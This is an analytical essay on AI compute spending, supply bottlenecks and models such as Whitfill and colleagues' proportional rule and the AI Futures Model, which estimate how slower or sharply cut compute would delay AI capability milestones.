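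Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors might not need to wait for a product if they could use better benchmarks or economic models to predict what a larger system would earn. Companies can also build data centers faster than the usual one to two years, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, governments could pay for a crash program, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Finally, the argument concerns a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of that compute for training.

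Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but had low confidence in its size. It said each tenfold increase might add only four months "instead of 8 months". The 8-month figure does not match its main estimate, which was a full year.

### Compute spending since 2025

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. In the simplified calculation, OpenAI's growth would already have fallen to about 1.8-fold a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

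Part of the gap comes from a low starting estimate. Epoch AI calculated the 2.2-fold rate by comparing OpenAI's spending in mid-2024 with mid-2025. Later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's spending for all of 2025 at around three times that of 2024. OpenAI's data center power also tripled in each of those years, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, again about three times the previous year's amount.

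Part of the recent growth in spending comes from higher prices, including the premium for short-term compute that Nolan describes, so Anthropic's compute has probably grown more slowly than its spending in recent months.

Developers also avoided long lead times by renting capacity that other companies had already built. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives Anthropic all the capacity of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic's lead time was close to that in the top row of the lead-time table, although the deal was far larger than $30 million.

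Investors were also quicker to commit money than Epoch AI had assumed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Lenders supplied much of the debt in early 2026, before revenue surged. They did not need to wait for returns because Google and Broadcom, which gain from TPU sales, agreed to cover some of the losses if tenants stopped paying. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the part of the TPU debt without this protection and 5.75% on most of the rest.

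Renting existing capacity will become harder as the leading developers use more of it. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require worldwide capital expenditure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

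Anthropic is already moving toward longer lead times. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers. It expects dedicated capacity to be cheaper than short-term rentals but must commit the money earlier. So the 2025 analysis was too pessimistic about individual developers in the short run, but it could still be right about the industry as a whole.

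### Power, chips and data

Electricity is often the slowest part of a data center project. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a US data center takes 18–24 months to build, while the average wait for power is four years. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time needed to get power affects a site's competitiveness most, ahead of construction costs, operating costs and taxes.

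Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a much shorter lead time, with the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, warns that a project can take more than four years from the purchase of land. The fastest projects probably secured power before construction began, so counting from the start of construction leaves out part of the wait. Developers with enough money can avoid the wait for power by renting sites that already have it. Anthropic's data center program uses five sites with several owners, who can build at the same time.

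Announced opening dates are a poor guide to when capacity will arrive. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reports that the firm SynMax used satellite images to find signs of delay at 40% of AI data center construction sites. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

The bottlenecks in chip production change over time. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, were in short supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processors were easier to get. One reader of Nesov's essay estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI chip production could therefore grow for a while in existing factories. Once that spare capacity runs out, growth will depend on new factories, and one ordered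 at the end of 2026 would probably open between 2029 and 2031.

Spending has less influence over the supply of training text. Many current models activate only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model of this kind would need 400 trillion tokens to make the best use of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can reuse text about five times with little loss, so the 36–40 trillion tokens used to train some 2025 models could be equivalent to up to 200 trillion.

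The data needed rises with the square root of compute. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 12.5 times larger, would need 3.5 times as much data, or 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov expects to work poorly. They can also train on video or on text that AI systems generate. Generated text works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, so a shortage of natural text would affect abilities in those fields much less than others.

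### Growth to 2030 and a possible slowdown afterward

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training compute can probably keep growing at its current pace until 2030 despite these limits. The largest training run that year would then use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and chip production could support 100,000 times as much. The largest runs would need 4–16 gigawatts of power, but the report projects that US power construction will support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so the upper part of that range is less certain than the overall conclusion suggests.

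The conclusion about chips applies only "if investment is sustained", and Bengio and colleagues call future investment a major reason why AI capabilities are uncertain. Their report includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. A large drop in investment is one possible cause of the stall, and lower returns for investors contribute to the slowdown. Both scenarios also include technical problems, so neither isolates the effect of funding.

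Nesov expects funding to become the main limit before 2030. The computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost was rising about 2.35-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

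If the budget for the largest system then stopped rising, its computing power would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028, computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold. Repeating that increase would take

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050.

Some readers of the essay thought this slowdown was too severe. Chip companies such as Nvidia charge far more than their chips cost to make, and they might have to cut prices if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing these profits could reduce the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. Another reader expected chip production to keep expanding and estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Under both estimates, growth would still be far slower than it has been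 recently.

Events since 2025 have weakened other parts of the argument. Nesov doubted that training models to reason would produce new abilities much beyond contest mathematics and programming, but Genewein and colleagues now list among AI's achievements a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Anthropic's revenue growth also makes it easier to imagine the commercial success that the forecast depends on. But the arithmetic still applies, because no plausible level of revenue would allow the cost of a training system to rise 2.35-fold every year for long.

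### Why funding cuts take time to affect capabilities

A funding cut mainly affects future orders, because much of the equipment that will arrive in the next two years is already under contract. Epoch AI reports that lenders are paying for Anthropic's TPU racks in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. The lenders supplied money for the data centers before construction began. Some current spending also buys leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

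Anthropic's commitments extend further, with about $448 billion of the $895 billion total due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). This averages about $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times what Anthropic now spends on compute, though the total includes some other costs. Anthropic would still owe this money if its customers left (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If it can pay, its compute will keep growing for years without new commitments.

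Even after the pipeline empties, lower spending reduces total capacity only if old equipment goes out of use faster than new equipment arrives. Suppose capacity has been tripling every year, each dollar buys 30% more compute than the year before, and no equipment goes out of use. If annual spending on deliveries then levels off, capacity still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If spending on deliveries halves instead and then stays flat, capacity grows about 1.4-fold in each of the first three years.

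Research may take even longer to slow down. One reader of Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn to use larger systems, and they can keep finding better methods for a while with the compute they already have. The reader also guessed, with low confidence, that after a complete halt in compute growth and hiring, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half.

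A single developer could suffer much sooner. It could lose short-term rentals within months, or move compute from experiments to paying customers. If Anthropic stopped paying for its TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The chips would probably keep running, though perhaps for another company.

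## How slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

In the paper that gives the 2029 and 2033 dates for month-long tasks, Whitfill and colleagues derive a rule for converting a forecast of R&D compute growth into a forecast of AI capabilities. Under their rule, if R&D compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon also takes twice as long to double.

### Deriving the rule

The model tracks four quantities over time:

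- Y, the time horizon at 50% success
- C, the compute used for training
- E, the compute used for experiments
- A, the algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute

The starting equation is

Y = F(A × C).

The time horizon depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F.

Experiments improve the methods according to

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much experimental compute to improve its methods twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this kind in 1995 to explain economic growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A:

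(1/A) × dA/dt = k × E^λ / A^β.

As methods improve, A^β rises and holds back further growth, so experimental compute has to keep rising just to maintain the pace.

Now write g(X) for the growth rate of any quantity X on a logarithmic scale. For something that grows fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39. The growth rate of A holds steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

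g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

If λ/β is 1 and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms also improve fourfold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, algorithmic progress eventually falls to the same rate. Once progress is close to that steady rate, the remaining gap halves every ln 2 / (λ × g(E)) years. With λ equal to 1, that is six months when compute grows fourfold a year and one year when it grows twofold. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment period because it is short when compute grows quickly.

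The growth rate of the time horizon follows from the starting equation:

g(Y) = ε × [g(C) + g(A)].

Here ε (epsilon) is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If a developer always splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, R. Substituting for g(A) gives

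g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R).

The last step relies on past data. The time horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this equation, that could happen only if ε was also constant, so that doubling effective compute lengthened the horizon by the same multiple at ten minutes as at two hours. If ε stays constant, the terms in front of g(R) form a single constant, c:

g(Y) = c × g(R).

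Whitfill and colleagues model the growth rate of the time horizon as c times the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. They estimated c from OpenAI's history because OpenAI had the most data on both. They worked out its compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, with some guesswork about which chips it used and what it paid. Compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1.

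### Testing the rule on models of different sizes

Any two quantities that grow exponentially form a straight line when plotted against each other on log scales, even if neither affects the other. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and a chart of its staff against time horizons could look just as convincing as one of compute against time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on dates.

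They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were built with almost the same methods but different amounts of training compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on log scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

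Across 30 data points, a single slope explained most of the variation within each group of results, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The fit was weakest for the largest models, whose time horizons rose less with extra compute. This may be because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the large ones with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the minimum that a well-balanced training run would need to predict text equally well, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

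The adjusted estimate of ε was about 0.454. With methods unchanged, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times as much compute.

Some leveling off remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as compute rises, the R-squared increased to 0.972, although a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. The forecast delays are longer in this version because a developer with slowly growing compute also gets less from each increase.

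The test supports only the link from training compute to the time horizon. It provides no evidence that slower growth in experimental compute would slow algorithmic progress, an assumption that accounts for about half of the predicted effect. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithmic progress contributes almost as much to 1 + λ/β as training compute does.

### How long the delays would be

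The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, growth slows from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues assume that after 2030 compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

The delay is about two years for week-long tasks at 50% success, four years for month-long tasks at 50% success, and seven years for month-long tasks at 80% success. If ε falls as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success grows to seven years. Whitfill and colleagues also published an online tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path of time horizons.

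Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the work remains when growth slows. Suppose a milestone was due D years after the start of the slowdown, and the growth rate then falls to a fraction f of its old value. The delay is

D × (1/f − 1).

If compute growth halves, a milestone due one year into the slowdown arrives a year late, and one due five years in arrives five years late. Milestones due before the slowdown begins are not delayed. By this formula, the milestone for month-long tasks could slip from 2029 to 2033 only if compute growth from 2028 fell to roughly a third of its old rate.

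Suppose AI has a time horizon of eight hours when compute growth slows. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/8), or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 31 months. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months and the total is 61 months.

The same AI has a shorter time horizon at 80% success. If that horizon is 1.6 hours, reaching 167 hours, or about a month of work, takes 6.7 doublings. That is 47 months at the old pace and 94 months at the slower one. The slowdown therefore delays month-long tasks by almost four years at 80% success, compared with about two and a half years at 50%.

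Slower growth also means that an error in the starting point shifts forecast dates by more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which take about eight months at the old pace and 17 months if growth halves. The doubling time could also change if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

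Fithian's reanalysis raises another problem for a constant ε. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so AI passed through that range quickly. Growth up to 2025 may therefore overstate how much a given increase in compute will achieve. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so a constant but lower ε may be more accurate for longer tasks.

### Research staff and the split of compute

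Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, although researchers also have to come up with ideas and write the code. In an appendix, they add the number of researchers, L, and replace E in the equation for algorithmic progress with

E^(1−α) × L^α.

They use an estimate of 0.67 for α, which gives labor twice the weight of compute. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still has its full effect and staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. If OpenAI also cut its hiring in proportion, as it might when money is short, the reduction would again be 50%.

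Other researchers give compute more weight. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling R&D compute with the same labor speeds up progress by 37%. Tadepalli uses the model to question METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI helps researchers produce ideas faster, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on the exact equation, but it does depend on Anthropic having added that compute.

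A developer could also soften a slowdown by shifting compute from experiments to training. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of R&D compute. If a developer raised this to a fifth, its training compute would double and its experimental compute would fall by 11%. With λ/β at 0.95, its effective compute would end up about 1.8 times as high as without the change. If effective compute would otherwise grow sevenfold a year, this gain equals three to four months of progress. The developer could do this only a few times before it had too little compute left for experiments.

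### How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

Better methods may matter more than this model implies. Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to training records that outside researchers lack. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable at the time.

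Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of these models used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). LessWrong user backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

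These figures make the size of the final training run look less important, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The $45 billion of equipment in the earlier conversion example could supply about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP a year, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 1% of that. A developer can use far more compute to find better methods than to train the final model with them. How much a funding slowdown would delay capabilities depends mainly on how many of those methods researchers could find with fewer experiments.

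The answer greatly changes the earlier example. Each row of this table shows how long AI would take to go from an eight-hour to a 167-hour horizon.

| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Fall in time horizon growth | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | None | 31 |
| Halved | Unaffected, and supplies three-quarters of growth in effective compute | 12.5% | 35 |
| Halved | Unaffected, and supplies half of growth in effective compute | 25% | 41 |
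| Halved | Depends on compute and on staff, who keep growing 1.6-fold a year | 45% | 56 |
| Halved | Depends on compute alone | 50% | 61 |

The delay is about four months if algorithmic progress drives most AI progress and doesn't depend on compute, and two and a half years if algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. Neither extreme is likely, because researchers can have ideas without more chips but usually need chips to test them.

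Slower compute growth could also reduce the value of ideas researchers have already found. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of a model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If runs stopped growing near the smaller size, developers would miss most of that gain.

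Davidson suggests measuring the effect by testing new methods at the previous compute scale. Suppose a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried them at the 2025 scale, it might find that the old methods needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. About a quarter of the measured progress on a log scale would then have come from using the methods in a larger run. Davidson thinks the real effect is small because companies probably compare methods every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. This is a guess about how companies track progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

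*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small models to help separate the effects of better training data and better model design. The study took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

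This is well below Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year, but the experiment used small models, so it would not capture any gain that appears only at large scale. Patel and Han argue that better model design helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. If compute stopped growing, this kind of research would lose much of its value. Work on data might suffer less, although researchers still have to train models on different collections of text to find the best one. Data quality may also matter less for large models than for the small ones in the experiment.

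Developers behind the leaders can improve their methods much faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match a given level of capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. The usual estimate for earlier years was about threefold. The new estimate counts only the most efficient models at each level. Most of these presumably came from developers that were catching up, which can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. Followers might therefore keep improving for some time after a funding slowdown at the leading companies.

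### METR's time horizons in 2026

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizons of models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than linear or faster-than-exponential growth did. When METR repeated the analysis in January 2026 with more tasks, the long-run doubling time was about six and a half months (196 days).

Growth has since been much faster. In late 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November report put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week, or 40 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from five hours to 40 amounts to three doublings in about a year.

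Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The proportional rule does not explain this acceleration. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. With c close to 1, R&D compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year too, but You estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Better chips increase the compute each dollar buys by perhaps 30% a year. To close the rest of the gap, the companies would have had to roughly double research's share of their compute every year. Unless the measurements are badly wrong, some of the acceleration must therefore have come from something other than more compute.

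OpenAI's published data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on material from its own codebase. A measure of the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so that stage of training cannot directly explain the change. Larger training runs, better data and better methods could all explain it, but the error figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

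AI may also be speeding up its own development, which Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that this effect caused Anthropic's acceleration.

The version of the model that includes labor gives a rough idea of how AI assistance with research could change the effect of a slowdown. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI assistance makes the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 28%. But AI systems that do research also need compute. If slower compute growth halved the growth of this workforce too, the reduction would return to 50%.

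If AI took over research completely, however, progress could accelerate even while compute growth slowed. Davidson describes a common test based on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, if r is above 1, each improvement in AI produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner, even with a fixed supply of hardware. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort AI can add, and progress fades unless compute keeps growing.

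Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. Month-long tasks are 2.1 doublings away from a 40-hour horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach them around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the four-year delay would not occur.

A slowdown would still delay harder tasks. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of work, takes 5.6 doublings. At the current pace, AI would get there in about July 2028. If growth fell to a third of that pace at the start of 2028, it would get there in about September 2029, 14 months later. This calculation extends the trend to tasks far longer than METR can measure reliably.

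Forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected slower progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour tasks by 2030. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there would take 1.4 doublings, which even at 14 months per doubling would happen around the end of 2027.

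Results on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to when AI can do the same amount of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores on a broader index into time horizons. But METR also finds that AI does worse on messy tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

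A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's horizon on real work doubled every seven months, as it has on benchmarks, it would take almost three years to reach the current benchmark level. At half that growth rate, it would take almost six years. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so even the longer estimate may be too short.

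## What a sudden deep cut in compute would do

A developer that defaulted on its debts, lost its leases or came under a legal limit on research could lose most of its R&D compute within weeks, much faster than a fall in new orders would reduce it. The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues doesn't work for such a loss, because it implies that a developer whose compute fell tenfold and then stayed flat would make no further progress. But that developer would still have its best model, a tenth of its chips, and researchers who could look for better methods.

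### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is detailed enough to simulate a cut like this. It divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third leads to superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans at nearly all mental work is twice their lead over the median professional.

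The model starts from METR's time horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then allows for slower growth in compute and staff, AI that speeds up research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the developer can run experiments. More effort raises software efficiency, which is the effective compute a developer gets from each FLOP.

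Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages that the model leaves out. The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the model is now more useful for comparing funding paths than for its dates.

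With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast the Automated Coder for early 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2039. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it would arrive in March 2031, only about a year late. In both cases the developer keeps its existing chips, so the loss builds up slowly, and a milestone that is already close is delayed only slightly. A tenfold cut, by contrast, would reduce research and training immediately.

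### Compute already spent and compute still to come

A funding cut reduces the compute a developer uses each year (a flow), but not the total it has already used for training (a stock). The results of that training remain in the weights of the developer's models.

The original AI Futures Model calculates effective compute by multiplying all the training compute ever used by current software efficiency. Two earlier models of AI progress, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, do the same. To simulate a sudden cut in these models, a forecaster has to choose how to treat the stock of past training compute, and both obvious choices give bad results.

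The forecaster could model the cut by dividing the stock of training compute by ten. Effective compute would then drop tenfold overnight, as if the developer had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on a smaller budget. The forecaster could instead keep the stock and let it grow more slowly, but each new method would then multiply the value of all past training, as if a discovery made after the cut could improve training runs finished years earlier.

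A version of the model adapted in 2026 avoids both problems by applying software efficiency only to new training:

dE/dt = T × S.

Here E is effective compute, T is the training compute used per year, and S is software efficiency. Better methods make each future FLOP more effective, but the developer has to use that FLOP to benefit.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer has accumulated 100 units of effective compute. It planned to use 200 units of training compute over the next year but can now use only 20. Its methods become four times as efficient during the year, with or without the cut. The slowdown in the last column is measured by comparing growth on a logarithmic scale, starting from 100.

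| Method | After a year without the cut | After a year with the cut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply stocks, with past training divided by ten | 1,200 | 120 | About 14-fold |
| Multiply stocks, with past training unchanged | 1,200 | 480 | About 1.6-fold |
| Apply better methods only to new training | 533 | 143 | About 4.7-fold |

### Deriving the slowdown

The example holds the pace of software improvement fixed, but a cut would slow that too. The adapted model uses the same kind of equation as Whitfill and colleagues for the growth of software efficiency:

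(1/S) × dS/dt = R / S^b,

where R is research effort and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The pace of overall progress is the growth rate of effective compute, which equals T × S / E, where S is software efficiency and E is effective compute. If T stays constant, this rate rises when software efficiency grows faster than effective compute and falls when it grows more slowly. The rates of overall progress and software progress therefore converge.

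We can compare two developers at the same level of capability, so E is the same for both. The first has kept its compute, while the second has had its compute cut and has 1/k of the first's training compute and 1/r of its research effort. The second reached this level later and with less training, so it must have better methods. We call its advantage in software efficiency m. If the second progresses N times more slowly than the first, two things must be true once the rates have settled.

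Its overall progress is slower because it has less training compute, but its better software makes up part of the loss:

N = k / m.

Its software progress is slower because it puts in less research effort, and also because it has already made the easier improvements:

N = r × m^b.

The first equation gives m = k/N. Putting this into the second gives N = r × (k/N)^b, and therefore

N = r^(1/(1+b)) × k^(b/(1+b)).

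The slowdown is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the fall in research effort and the fall in compute. If improvements never get harder to find, b is zero and N equals r. If they get harder very quickly, better software can hardly make up for the missing training compute, and N approaches k.

Suppose a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort fourfold, and b is 1. Then

N = √4 × √10 ≈ 6.3.

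The cut developer's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the other developer's was at the same level of capability.

The slowdown is worst at the start. Overall progress immediately falls to a tenth of its old pace, because the developer does a tenth as much training with the same methods. Software progress falls only to a quarter of its old pace. If software efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, overall progress would recover to about an eighth of its old pace after one year and a seventh after two, and then approach 1/6.3 of it.

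### How large and how certain the slowdown is

Simulations with the adapted model give a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. At the median settings, the slowdown ranges only from 5.2 to about 6 depending on how capable AI is when the cut happens. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median is about five, because human researchers do more of the work then and losing chips does not reduce their number.

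Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The other main unknown is how strongly software progress depends on the compute available for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated this elasticity by polling AI researchers.

The model also treats training as one continuous run that never restarts. Developers sometimes have to train an AI system from scratch, for example to use a new design, and this would take much longer with a tenth of the compute. A real cut could therefore slow progress more than the model predicts. But the model also assumes that the developer cuts training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. A developer could probably limit the slowdown by protecting whichever of these mattered most.

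The sixfold slowdown for a developer whose compute falls tenfold and stays there is relative to one whose compute stays at its old level. A milestone that would take one year with the old compute would take six years after the cut. Most forecasts assume that compute keeps growing, so forecasters can't just multiply their timelines by six.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a simpler model for comparing all these cases. It covers the period between full coding automation and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. Gan's scenario assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the period lasts 18 months at full speed. The other rows follow from the same equation.

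| Research compute | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Stays at its starting level | 32 months |
| Falls tenfold, then doubles every six months | 33 months |
| Falls tenfold and stays there | 100 months |

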